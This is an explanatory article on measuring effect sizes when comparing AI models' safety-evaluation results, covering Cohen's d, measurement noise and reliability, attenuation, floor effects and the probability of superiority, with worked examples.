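# Effect sizes for comparing AI models in safety evaluations

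## What a comparison of two models' safety results measures

An effect size measures how large a difference is. In AI safety testing, the difference is usually between two models, such as a company's new model and the one it replaces, or the models of two rivals. Both take the same safety evaluation, a set of test cases that give a model the opportunity to do something harmful or deceptive, and the evaluators want to know which model misbehaves more and by how much. Most of the statistics used to measure the size of the difference come from psychology, medicine and educational testing. Noise in the results makes many of these statistics too small, so two models look more alike than they are. This is a problem in a safety evaluation because a small difference from a model already in use can seem reassuring.

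### From scenarios to a table of results

A scenario is one test case, such as a request for help with making a poison, or a simulated office task in which the model could cover up its own mistake. The evaluators give every scenario to every model they compare. They often repeat each scenario several times because a language model's answers are partly random, so it can behave well on one run and badly on the next. A judge, which can be a person but is increasingly another language model, then grades each response with either a flag (harmful, yes or no) or a score on a scale.

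The evaluations produce a long table. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library for comparing models that takes one row per result, with columns for the test item, the model and the score, plus an optional column that numbers repeated runs of the same item. An effect size reduces two models' rows to a single number. If the scores are flags, the natural summary of each model is its failure rate, the share of scenarios in which it shows the unwanted behaviour; for graded scores, it is the average.

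### How large, and how sure

Comparisons most often come with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the recorded one if the models did not really differ. A small p-value supports the claim that some difference exists, but it is a poor guide to how large the difference is. The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* illustrates this with children's clothes. A p-value lets researchers claim that children grow as they age, but a parent deciding which size to buy needs to know how much they grow, which is about 6 centimetres a year.

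The reason is visible in the formula for t, the statistic from which the usual test of two averages derives its p-value:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / (SD × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

SD is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from its average, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of scores. Removing the square-root term leaves the standardised mean difference, d. If two models differ at all, t therefore grows and the p-value falls toward zero as evaluators add scenarios, while d settles around one value.

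With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes highly statistically significant. *Effect Sizes* describes an experiment in which Facebook hid some emotional posts from its users. Hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words in users' own updates by 0.1 percentage points. With more than 300,000 users, the p-value was below 0.001, even though the effect size d was 0.02, a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

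A small test can miss a difference that a large test would detect. Chandrahas reanalysed the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for the number of comparisons, a gap of 1.5 percentage points between two neighbours in the ranking was statistically significant, but a gap of 1.3 points was not. On a safety evaluation with 200 scenarios, neither gap would be close to significant.

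A report can give both an effect size and measures of statistical uncertainty. The sample report in *evalci* gives a difference of 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.0 and a p-value of 0.002, based on 1,319 items. The effect size is 3.1, and the interval shows how precise that estimate is.

That 3.1 is also a raw effect size, in the units of the original measurement. A standardised effect size divides the raw difference by a standard deviation. Standardising helps when the units mean little to the reader, or when two studies use different scales. It also makes the result depend on the spread of the scores. *Effect Sizes* points out that a difference of half a point gives d = 0.25 in a study where the standard deviation is 2 and d = 0.5 where it is 1. Some safety evaluations produce results that most people can interpret, such as ten extra failures per hundred scenarios. Ten extra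 points on a language model's 0–100 scale of misbehaviour are much harder to interpret, which is why people are tempted to standardise.

### True scores and measurement noise

Run a scenario again, or ask the judge to grade the same response again, and the score may change. Classical test theory, the framework that psychologists built for examinations and mental tests, deals with this through one equation:

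recorded score = true score + noise

The true score of a scenario is the average score it would get if the whole procedure were repeated endlessly with the same model, scenario and judge. Measurement noise is the difference between a single recorded score and that average. Here it comes mainly from the model's run-to-run variation and the judge's inconsistency. Traub explains in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* that this definition makes noise uncorrelated with the true score. The only further assumption the theory needs is that the noise in one measurement is independent of the noise in any other.

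Spearman (1910), the British psychologist whose work started the theory, reports that early critics objected to that assumption because practice or fatigue changes a person between tests, so the second test may not measure the same thing as the first. This objection is much weaker for language models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that a language model can answer the same question many times independently, whereas people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts.

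Since the true scores and the noise are uncorrelated, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. Reliability, written ρ, is the true part of the total:

ρ = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

The ratio runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Liu, Hong and Tong (2026) give the same ratio under its other common name, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). They work in brain imaging, where the repeated measurements come from human subjects. Here, each scenario takes the place of a subject.

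A constructed example, GRADED, makes this concrete. A judge scores misbehaviour from 0 to 100, and higher is worse. Model A averages 55 and model B averages 45. For each model, the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 across scenarios, and the noise has a standard deviation of 15. The variances are 400 and 225, which add up to 625, so the recorded scores have a standard deviation of 25 and ρ = 400/625 = 0.64. Assume that all these quantities follow normal, bell-shaped curves. (This can't be quite right, as it puts about 5% of each model's recorded scores outside the 0–100 scale, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

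A reliability of 0.64 looks ordinary for a language-model judge. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) had two such judges score the same responses 50 times each and found ICCs between 0.58 and 0.77, so 23–42% of the variance in scores was measurement error. A single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, while the average gaps between competing responses were only 0.19 to 0.36 points. The responses came from general questions, not safety scenarios, and the study repeated only the judging. Reliability could easily be lower in an evaluation where the model's own behaviour also varies from run to run.

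ρ depends on both the judge's noise and the spread of the true scores, which appears in the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. If the noise in GRADED stays at 15 but the scenarios are so similar that the true standard deviation falls from 20 to 10, ρ drops from 0.64 to 0.31 with the same judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) nevertheless comes close to reading ρ as a grade for the judge alone. It explains ρ = 0.7 as 70% true differences in quality and 30% measurement error, treats values above 0.7 as acceptable, and takes a low value as a sign that a model is unfit to judge.

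Zhu (2026) shows this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* for KR-20, a related reliability coefficient that depends on how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the responses. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as Zhu widened the spread of the responses. On a real set of graded answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 with the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 with error-free verdicts. A value of ρ therefore applies to a particular judge, set of scenarios and model, and it may not carry over to the next evaluation.

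### Attenuation

The idea that noise makes relationships look weaker than they are goes back to a 1904 paper by Charles Spearman. Traub recounts that Karl Pearson, the leading statistician of the day, had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers for both physical and mental characteristics. Spearman had noticed that repeated measurements of the same person's mental ability disagree, and he realised that this must pull any correlation with ability toward zero. Using reliability figures from his own work, he put the corrected correlation for mental ability at 0.8. Pearson replied in print that the correction formula was "clearly wrong" because it could give correlations above 1. Spearman published a proof of the formula in 1907 and attributed the impossible values to sampling error.

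Attenuation is the name for this shrinkage, and it affects comparisons of two groups as well as correlations. It spares some measures. In GRADED, noise that averages zero leaves the two averages at 55 and 45, so the raw difference remains 10 points. But anyone who standardises that difference divides it by the recorded standard deviation of 25 when the true one is 20, and gets too small a number. Where a measure does shrink, it shrinks toward its own "no difference" value, which is not always zero:

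| Measure | What it compares | Value when the models do not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | Average scores, in points on the judge's scale | 0 |
| Standardised mean difference (d) | Average scores, in standard deviations | 0 |
| Probability of superiority (PS) | A random score from each model: the chance that A's is higher, ties counted half | 0.5 |
| Cliff's delta | The chance that A scores higher minus the chance that B does | 0 |
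| Difference in failure rates | One failure rate minus the other | 0 |
| Ratio of failure rates, or of the odds of failure | One divided by the other | 1 |
| Win rate | How often A comes out ahead of B on a scenario, ties counted half | 0.5 |

### Sampling error

People also use the word "noise" more broadly than this. In a 2017 interview with Retraction Watch, *Why traditional statistics are often "counterproductive to research the human sciences"*, Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman defined it as random error that obscures a signal, and included both the variability of small samples and poor measuring instruments. For effect sizes, sampling variability and poor measurement need separate treatment.

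Sampling error comes from testing only some of the possible scenarios, so it would exist even if every measurement were perfect. Wang gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Both models would give the same answers if tested again, so there is no measurement noise. But a different draw of 100 questions would typically move a model's total by about 5, so B's lead of 2 is weak evidence that B is better.

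This kind of error is as likely to raise the recorded difference as to lower it, and it tends to shrink as scenarios are added. Suppose that in GRADED the true difference is 10, each model is tested on its own separate set of scenarios, and the recorded averages are exactly 55 and 45. With 20 scenarios per model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 26 and the p-value is about 0.21. With 200 per model, the interval runs from about 5 to 15 and the p-value is far below 0.001.

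Adding scenarios does not reduce attenuation. With a million scenarios, the recorded standard deviation in GRADED would still be 25, and an evaluator would have a precise estimate of a d that is too small. The old textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* warned that this is a gap which "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen".

Repeating each scenario and averaging the results does help. Wang splits the variance of a model's results into variance between answers to the same question, which averaging reduces, and variance between questions, which it does not change. In GRADED with 200 scenarios per model, the difference between the averages has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2.5 points. Endless repetition would reduce that only to 2.0 points, all of it sampling error from the choice of scenarios.

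Wang calls the variation between questions "data noise" because it makes the overall average depend on which questions are in the test. In the formula for reliability, the same variation is the variance of the true scores, which counts as signal. Both usages are correct, so a reader who sees a claim that an evaluation is "mostly noise" has to check which kind of noise the claim refers to.

### Systematic judge error

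Repeating the evaluation or adding scenarios will not correct for a judge that is wrong in the same way every time. Spearman distinguished "accidental" errors from "regular" ones and, as Traub reports, insisted that his correction applied only to accidental errors.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, check short science answers against ten-line checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge's errors were lopsided. It credited 10.4% of the points that were absent but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The errors also clustered, with five of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. If the wording of a line causes an error, running the judge again will probably produce the same error.

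How a judge's errors affect a comparison depends on the measure. If the judge in GRADED is too harsh and adds 5 points to every score, the averages become 60 and 50, and the difference is still 10. Errors in yes/no flags can't shift every result equally, because an error on a harmful response always lowers the recorded failure rate and an error on a harmless one always raises it. The two kinds of error would cancel only by luck. Evaluators therefore describe such a judge with two numbers: sensitivity, the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and specificity, the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmless.

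In the second constructed example, FLAGGED, model A's true failure rate is 20% and model B's is 10%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it catches 90 of every 100 harmful responses and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 harmless ones, whichever model wrote them. A real judge's error rates may differ between models. Zhu lists a preference for their own writing among the documented failings of language-model judges, so if the judge is a version of model A, it may judge A more leniently than B. This is called differential error, and it can shift the measured difference between the models in either direction.

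## Raw and standardised mean differences

The simplest effect size for graded scores is the raw difference between the averages, which is 10 points in GRADED. Some fields use "effect size" to mean this raw difference. For example, *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024), which covers online experiments, applies the term to the raw difference between two groups in a randomised trial. Psychologists more often mean a standardised difference.

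A ten-point difference on a judge's scale could separate a curt refusal from a polite one, or a vague answer from a usable recipe for poison. Two judges with different instructions may also spread the same responses over different parts of the scale. Standardising the difference is an attempt to remove its dependence on the judge's units.

### Cohen's d, Hedges' g and Glass's delta

The most common standardised difference is Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

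d = (mean of A − mean of B) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √( ((n_A − 1) × SD_A² + (n_B − 1) × SD_B²) / (n_A + n_B − 2) )

The pooled standard deviation combines the two models' spreads and gives more weight to the model with more scores. Cohen wanted a "pure number" that doesn't depend on any unit of measurement, as *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) recounts. In GRADED both models' recorded scores have a standard deviation of 25, so the recorded d is 10/25 = 0.40. If the judge's scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the gap would be 1 point and the standard deviation 2.5, so d would still be 0.40.

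In small samples d comes out slightly too large on average. Hedges' g corrects for this, and Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula:

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n_A + n_B) − 9))

With 20 scenarios per model, the factor is 0.98, which reduces 0.40 to 0.39. With 200, it is 0.998, and 0.40 is still 0.40 after rounding. Lakens recommends reporting g anyway, since it is just as easy to calculate. The factor depends only on the number of scores, so g does not correct for measurement noise.

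Glass's delta divides the raw difference by the standard deviation of one group, usually the control group. In a safety comparison, the natural control is the model already in use. Lakens recommends Glass's delta whenever the two standard deviations differ substantially, in which case the choice of group matters a lot. Suppose that model B in GRADED behaved more uniformly, so that its true scores had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20. With the same noise of 15, its recorded scores would have a standard deviation of about 18. The raw gap would still be 10, but Glass's delta would be 0.55 if the evaluator divided by B's standard deviation and 0.40 if they divided by A's. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation, with equal numbers of scenarios, would give 0.46.

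When two groups have different spreads, pooling them makes d depend on how many scores each group contributes. *Meta-analysis of ratios of sample variances* (2014) shows this with simulated data. One group had an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the other an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and together they always had 200 observations. As the less variable group grew from 10 observations to 190, the average d rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8, although the two populations had not changed. Evaluators who give every scenario to every model avoid this problem, since equal numbers of scores give the two spreads equal weight. The problem can return when they compare their results with published results from a larger or smaller test.

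Lakens complains that researchers use the name "Cohen's d" for quantities they calculate differently. *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals* (Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau, 2018) also covers versions for paired data, such as two models' scores on the same scenarios. If a report gives a d without its formula, readers therefore can't tell which version it is.

### The choice of denominator

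What the standard deviation is taken over matters much more than the fairly small choice between A's spread, B's spread and a mixture of the two. An evaluation of language models contains several kinds of variation, and dividing the gap between two models by the standard deviation of any of them gives something that looks like a d. The table shows the results for the 10-point gap in GRADED. The last row assumes a wider group of models whose average scores have a standard deviation of 8.

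| Standard deviation of ... | Value | 10 points divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| True scores across scenarios | 20 | 0.50 |
| Recorded scores across scenarios | 25 | 0.40 |
| Repeated runs of a single scenario | 15 | 0.67 |
| Repeated runs of a model's average over 200 scenarios | 1.06 | 9.4 |
| Average scores across a group of models | 8 | 1.25 |

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five language models for political bias using the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores answers on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Each model answered four times in each of three languages. The study measured how far each model's scores moved between languages, but the same question about the denominator arises when comparing different models.

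GPT-3.5 moved 2.125 units on the economic axis from English to Spanish, and GPT-4o moved −1.462 units on the social axis. Levy Yeyati and colleagues first divided these raw shifts by the standard deviation of the five models' English positions, which gave 4.24 for GPT-3.5 and −1.64 for GPT-4o. They then divided the raw shifts by the standard deviation of the shifts across repeated runs, which gave 3.38 and −4.44. GPT-3.5's shift is more than twice the size of GPT-4o's by the first method but smaller by the second.

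The reversal comes entirely from the denominators. On the economic axis, the five models' scores in English were close together (a standard deviation of 0.501), while their shifts varied considerably from run to run (0.630). On the social axis, the models were further apart (0.893) and the runs more consistent (0.330). Adding a sixth model with an extreme economic score would have made GPT-3.5's shift look smaller on the first measure, even if GPT-3.5's answers stayed the same.

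*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) shows how much these spreads can differ. Its question-answering experiment tested four language models in 12 languages and sampled five answers to each question. For each model, the standard deviation of scores across languages was between 5 and 12 points, while the standard deviation across repeated samples averaged between 0.4 and 0.8 points. A 10-point gap between two such models would be a standardised difference of roughly 1 or 2 if divided by the first standard deviation, and well above 10 if divided by the second.

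Sälevä and colleagues' own "effect sizes" use another denominator, the standard error of the difference. In their second experiment, models had to find names of people, places and organisations in 61 datasets. Glot500 beat mBERT by 12.24 points when both were trained on data from all the datasets combined. Sälevä and colleagues put the effect size of this gap at 41.70 with the 61 datasets held fixed, and at 3.61 when they repeatedly drew 10 datasets at random. Because both figures are differences divided by their standard errors, they behave like t statistics rather than Cohen's d, and grow with the length of the test.

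The order of the effects changed here too. With the datasets fixed, the 12.24-point gap had an effect size of 41.70, while Glot500's 8.63-point gap over another version of mBERT, trained on each dataset separately, had an effect size of 18.73. With 10 datasets drawn at random, the larger gap had the smaller effect size (3.61 against 4.14), probably because the first version of mBERT was very uneven across languages, so the size of its deficit depended heavily on which datasets were drawn.

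All of these denominators are valid, but they serve different purposes. Dividing by the spread across runs shows how easily the gap would stand out if someone repeated the test. Dividing by the spread across models shows a model's position relative to its competitors, and the result changes when the list of competitors does. Cohen's d usually divides by the spread across scenarios, which depends on the choice of scenarios. An evaluation that mixes trivial requests with extreme ones will have a large spread and therefore a small d.

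### How noise shrinks d

Noise shrinks d by a factor that depends only on the reliability. The derivation takes three steps, and the online textbook chapter *Classical Measurement Errors* presents it similarly.

First, take the averages. Noise that averages zero leaves them unchanged, so apart from sampling error

recorded raw difference = true raw difference

Second, take the spread. Rearranging the definition of reliability (ρ = true variance / recorded variance) gives

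recorded SD = true SD / √ρ

Third, divide the first result by the second:

recorded d = true raw difference / (true SD / √ρ) = true d × √ρ

In GRADED, ρ is 0.64 and its square root is 0.8, so the true d of 0.50 becomes a recorded d of 0.40. (Dividing the recorded d by √ρ reverses the shrinkage, provided that the evaluator has a good estimate of ρ.)

Measurement error multiplies d by the square root of the reliability, so d shrinks by a smaller proportion than reliability does. *The Coin Flip Judge* found reliabilities of 0.58 to 0.77 for two language-model judges, which would cut d by 12–24%. Reliability would have to fall to 0.25 to halve d.

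Random error affects raw and standardised differences differently, so people who ignore the distinction can easily misunderstand each other when discussing its effects. Replication Index's *Confused about Effect Sizes?* (2018) criticises a well-known article on measurement error by the statisticians Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman for failing to separate the two.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces the shrinkage. Suppose a second team runs every scenario in GRADED four times, has the judge grade each response once, and averages the four scores. The noise variance falls from 225 to 56.25, reliability rises from 0.64 to 0.88, and the recorded d becomes 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the first team, which ran each scenario once. Both teams tested the same two models on the same scenarios with the same judge, and both found a gap of 10 points. A reader who sees only the two values of d would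 probably conclude that the second team found a bigger difference.

The gain depends on what the team repeats. If it collects one response per scenario and has the judge grade it four times, only the judge's share of the noise averages out. Suppose the judge accounts for 81 of the 225 units of noise variance and the model's run-to-run behaviour for the other 144. Grading each response four times would then raise d only from 0.40 to 0.42.

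A developer who wants a new model to look similar to the old one therefore has an incentive to use a noisier judge and run each scenario only once, because both make d smaller. This is also the cheapest way to run the test.

### Evidence from simulations

The square-root rule is old, but some researchers still think poor reliability is harmless when they compare groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, collect examples from recent psychology papers, including one that calls reliability "not very relevant or informative" for such comparisons. They attribute this view to a confusion between differences across separate groups and changes within the same people from one condition to another. A task that produces nearly the same change in everyone gives a strong within-person effect but leaves little spread between people, so its reliability is low, which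 is the "reliability paradox" of the title.

Karvelis and Diaconescu simulated people with a symptom score and a mental task score, fixing the true correlation between the two. They split these people into groups, either at the median symptom score or by treating the 10% with the worst symptoms as "patients", and compared the groups' task scores while varying the amount of noise. As reliability fell, d shrank along the square-root curve, closely when the true correlation was 0.5 but less closely when it was 0.9. At 0.9, the symptom score is so strongly related to the task score that splitting people on it produces groups whose task scores are far from bell-shaped.

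They also derived the rule algebraically for groups that exist independently of the measurement, such as the treatment and control groups in a trial. This case applies to comparisons of AI models because we know which model wrote each response. When patients or controls are put in the wrong group, the difference shrinks further.

The more useful result for AI evaluation concerns unequal reliabilities. One model may behave much more erratically than the other, or the judge may find its responses harder to grade. If the true spreads are equal but the reliabilities are ρ_A and ρ_B, then

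recorded d = true d × √( 2 × ρ_A × ρ_B / (ρ_A + ρ_B) )

The fraction under the root is the harmonic mean of the two reliabilities, an average that lies nearer to the lower one. If the noise for model B in GRADED had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, B's reliability would be 0.80 and the recorded d would be 0.42.

A further formula allows the true spreads to differ as well:

recorded d = true d × √( (SD_A² + SD_B²) / (SD_A²/ρ_A + SD_B²/ρ_B) )

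where SD_A and SD_B are the standard deviations of the true scores. The more uniform version of model B is an example, with a true standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of only 0.31. The true d is 0.63 and the recorded d is 0.46. Someone who used the simpler formula for unequal reliabilities would expect 0.41.

Both formulas need a d whose denominator weights the two variances equally, regardless of the number of scores. Karvelis and Diaconescu warn that the pooled version is unsuitable when the true variances differ, though it works just as well when they are roughly equal. They also warn that the formulas may be imprecise for data that are strongly non-normal or contain outliers. This seriously limits their use in safety evaluations, where a typical result could be many scores near zero and a few very high ones. Their evidence is simulations and algebra, so it confirms how the shrinkage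 works but doesn't measure its size for any real judge.

The rule describes how reliability affects the recorded d when the true d is fixed. If the raw gap stays fixed and the scenarios change, reliability and d can move in opposite directions. In the version of GRADED with more similar scenarios, where both models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 and reliability is only 0.31, the recorded d rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The true d rises from 0.50 to 1.00 because the same 10-point gap is divided by a much smaller standard deviation.

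### Effect size or detectability?

For these reasons, some statisticians object to calling d an effect size. In *Rethinking Cohen's d*, Brandmaier (2026) argues that d mixes the size of an effect with the reliability of the measuring instrument, and suggests that the letter should stand for "detectability", the degree to which an observer can notice the effect. An earlier version was titled *Stop calling Cohen's d an effect size*. Brandmaier says in the published abstract that people have known about the problem for decades.

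The proposal suits one common use of d very well, which is working out how many scenarios a test needs. A standard formula, which Karvelis and Diaconescu also use, gives the total number of scores needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result as 4 × (2.8/d)². If each model gets its own set of scenarios, 98 scenarios per model are needed at the recorded d of 0.40 in GRADED. The number falls to 72 with four runs per scenario, and would be 63 with a perfect measurement. The d in this calculation should include measurement noise because the next test will contain it too. An evaluator who used the true d of 0.50 to plan a test with one run per scenario would test too few scenarios.

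Researchers usually standardise mean differences so that they can compare or combine studies that used different scales. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) quotes Grissom and Kim giving this reason, and Lakens gives the examples of a 7-point and a 9-point scale, or a questionnaire and a physiological measurement. The same problem arises in AI safety. If one laboratory's judge grades deception from 1 to 7 and another's from 0 to 100, nobody can meaningfully average their raw differences, but two values of d at least look comparable.

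Values of d from two laboratories may not be comparable if their judges differ in noise or their scenarios differ in variety. Suppose the laboratories test the same pair of models, and the true d is 0.50 on both scales. If one judge has a reliability of 0.81 and the other 0.36, the laboratories will report 0.45 and 0.30, and an average of the two will partly reflect the judges' reliability. Brandmaier proposes adjusting d for unreliability before using it in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of several studies). This removes the effect of the noise, but the laboratories' scenarios may still differ in how varied they are, and the adjustment can't correct for that.

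Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020) question whether standardised differences should be a default. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who wrote in 1969 that "only bad reasons seem to come to mind" for preferring correlations to coefficients in the original units. In their view, scientists shouldn't assume that standardising makes a comparison meaningful. This objection is strongest when both models took the same evaluation with the same judge. The units already match, so the only benefit of dividing by a standard deviation is a more familiar number, and the result then depends on noise and on the choice of scenarios. The case for d is much better when the scales differ, but reports should still give the raw difference and the standard deviation beside it, so that readers can calculate d themselves.

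### Near the floor of the scale

So far, noise in the judge's scores has not biased the raw difference, but that result depends on the noise averaging zero at every level of misbehaviour. This assumption fails on a scale with a lowest possible score, because when a response deserves a 0, the judge can only give the right score or one that is too high.

Suppose two models behave very well, so that every response from model C should score 0 and every response from model D should score 10. The judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, but any score that would fall below 0 is recorded as 0. Half of C's scores would have been negative, so this raises its average from 0 to about 6. D's average rises less, from 10 to about 12.3, because fewer of its scores would have been negative. The recorded gap is therefore 6.3 points instead of 10. Noise has reduced the raw difference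 by more than a third, even though noise is not supposed to affect it.

The cut-off also narrows the two models' spreads by different amounts, so the √ρ rule no longer describes how d changes. Averaging more runs doesn't help either, because if each score is too high by some amount on average, the mean of four scores is too high by the same amount.

If a true score is defined as the average of endless repeated measurements, the noise averages zero by definition, even at the floor, and C's true score is 6. The raw difference is then an unbiased estimate of a gap of 6.3 points, but that gap is no longer the difference in behaviour the evaluators wanted to measure. *Classical Measurement Errors* also describes an alternative definition, in which a true score is a real quantity that exists independently of the measurement. C's true score is then 0 and the noise is biased upward. The two definitions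 give different names to the same compression.

GRADED avoids most of this because its averages are in the middle of the scale. Cutting off all its impossible scores, below 0 and above 100, would shrink the raw gap by only about half a point. Safety evaluations of well-trained models often won't avoid it, because developers hope these models will score near 0 on nearly every scenario. The closer the models get to that goal, the more the scale compresses the remaining differences. One model could really misbehave several times as much as another and still have a similar average, because both averages would be made up largely of the judge's false alarms. The reverse happens at the top of a scale, where noise can only push scores down.

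### "Small", "medium" and "large"

Cohen offered rough benchmarks for d of 0.2 (small), 0.5 (medium) and 0.8 (large). They are probably the best-known numbers in the subject, and many readers apply them to any d they see. Lakens calls them arbitrary and would use them only when a finding is so new that nothing comparable exists. *The reporting of effect sizes* quotes a 2019 passage in which the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer told their colleagues to stop "mindlessly using" the benchmarks and added that Cohen himself came to disavow them.

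The benchmarks for d don't show how much a difference matters for safety, because the formula doesn't take consequences into account. Lakens points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicide rates would matter a great deal even with a d of 0.1. Suppose that true scores above 90 mean that an AI model's response gives real help with something dangerous. Two models with averages of 47 and 45 and a standard deviation of 20 have a d of 0.1, half the benchmark for a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model with the higher average gives dangerous help on about 1.6% of scenarios and the other on about 1.2%, a difference of roughly 3,600 cases per million. On a scale that measures how preachy a model's refusals are, a d of 0.8 might be no more than an annoyance.

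A "large" difference can also be far too small for a particular purpose. Karvelis and Diaconescu cite a requirement that a diagnostic measure have a standardised difference of at least 1.66 to classify 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy correctly. That is about twice Cohen's threshold for "large".

The labels have all the denominator's problems too, so they can change even when neither model has become more or less dangerous. In GRADED, the difference of 0.50 between true scores is "medium", but noise from the judge lowers the recorded d below that threshold. If the scenarios are more alike, the recorded d rises to 0.55 and the difference is "medium" again.

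Dropping the labels doesn't justify calling a small difference important, though. Primbs et al. (2022), responding to psychologists who had defended the value of small effects, worry that such arguments could justify any small effect. They want evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument, for each claim that an effect has consequences, and they recommend judging effect sizes relative to other effects. In a safety evaluation, the difference between two models could be compared with the difference between the developer's two previous models on the same scenarios with the same judge. If the previous models differed by 3 points, a difference of 10 is substantial for that evaluation. How much harm a 10-point difference would cause still depends on what the judge was scoring and how often users would put the model in situations like the ones tested.

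## Probability of superiority and Cliff's delta

The probability of superiority (PS) compares scores in pairs, so it doesn't use standard deviations. It is the chance that a randomly chosen score from model A is higher than a randomly chosen score from model B, with ties counted as half. PS is 0.5 if neither model tends to score higher, and 1 if every score from A is higher than every score from B. The name can mislead in safety evaluations, because on a scale where higher scores mean more misbehaviour, a PS above 0.5 means that A tends to behave worse than B.

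The statisticians Wolfe and Hogg introduced the probability of superiority in 1971. McGraw and Wong renamed it the "common language effect size" in 1992 because they expected people without statistical training to understand it more easily than the alternatives. Experiments with readers have since tested that expectation. Their standard example is height. *CL*, a university handout by Wuensch (2015), reports that young American men averaged 69.7 inches and women 64.3, and that a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time.

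### Counting pairs

McGraw and Wong calculated PS from averages and standard deviations, on the assumption that scores follow bell curves. Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, criticised that version, and their alternative, which they labelled A, simply counts pairs:

PS = (pairs in which A scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (n_A × n_B)

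Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, work through a set small enough to do by hand. Suppose a judge gives three of model A's responses the scores 2, 3 and 4, and three of model B's the scores 1, 2 and 3. That makes nine pairs:

| | B scores 1 | B scores 2 | B scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 2 | A higher | tie | B higher |
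| A scores 3 | A higher | A higher | tie |
| A scores 4 | A higher | A higher | A higher |

A is higher in six pairs and level in two, so PS = (6 + 1)/9 = 0.78.

Cliff's delta, named after the psychologist Norman Cliff, is the share of pairs in which A scores higher minus the share in which B does. Here it is (6 − 1)/9 = 0.56, which equals 2 × PS − 1. The rank-biserial correlation, which Cureton introduced in 1956, equals Cliff's delta when the two groups of scores are independent.

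Many evaluators calculate PS without noticing, because it is part of the Mann–Whitney test, a common significance test for scores that don't follow a bell curve. The test ranks all six scores together and gives tied scores their average rank: 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 4.5, 6. A's ranks add up to 13. Subtracting the lowest possible total for three scores (1 + 2 + 3 = 6) gives the test statistic, U = 7. Dividing U by the nine pairs gives a PS of 0.78. *Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size* (Metsämuuronen, 2025) does the same calculation with groups of 12 and 11 scores. U is 92.5 out of 132 pairs, so PS is 0.701 and Cliff's delta is 0.402.

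Medical researchers know PS as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a test separates the sick from the healthy. Here, the test is the judge's score, used to guess which model wrote a response. The ROC curve plots the share of A's responses that score above each possible cut-off against the share of B's, and the area under the curve is PS. This equivalence is useful because most research on how noise affects PS comes from medicine and uses the name AUC.

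Some researchers prefer odds. *Success-Odds* (2020) uses PS/(1 − PS), which is 3.5 in the small example. All of these numbers carry the same information:

| Name | Calculation from PS | Small example | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS, Vargha and Delaney's A, AUC | PS | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Mann–Whitney U | PS × n_A × n_B | 7 | 4.5 |
| Cliff's delta, rank-biserial correlation | 2 × PS − 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
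| Success odds | PS / (1 − PS) | 3.5 | 1 |

Metsämuuronen observes that neither the names nor the direction is fixed in the literature. His 0.701 becomes 0.299 if the other group comes first, so a report has to state which model's scores are higher.

PS in this form compares each of A's scores with each of B's, including scores from different scenarios. Comparing the two models within each scenario is a separate calculation, and so is a win rate in which a judge chooses between two responses shown side by side.

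### Unequal steps and yes/no flags

PS depends only on which of two scores is higher. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves it unchanged, as Demler and Demler (2023) note in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*. If the judge in the small example had used 0, 1, 10 and 100 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the raw difference between the averages would have risen from 1 to 33 and d would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.86, but PS would still have been 0.78.

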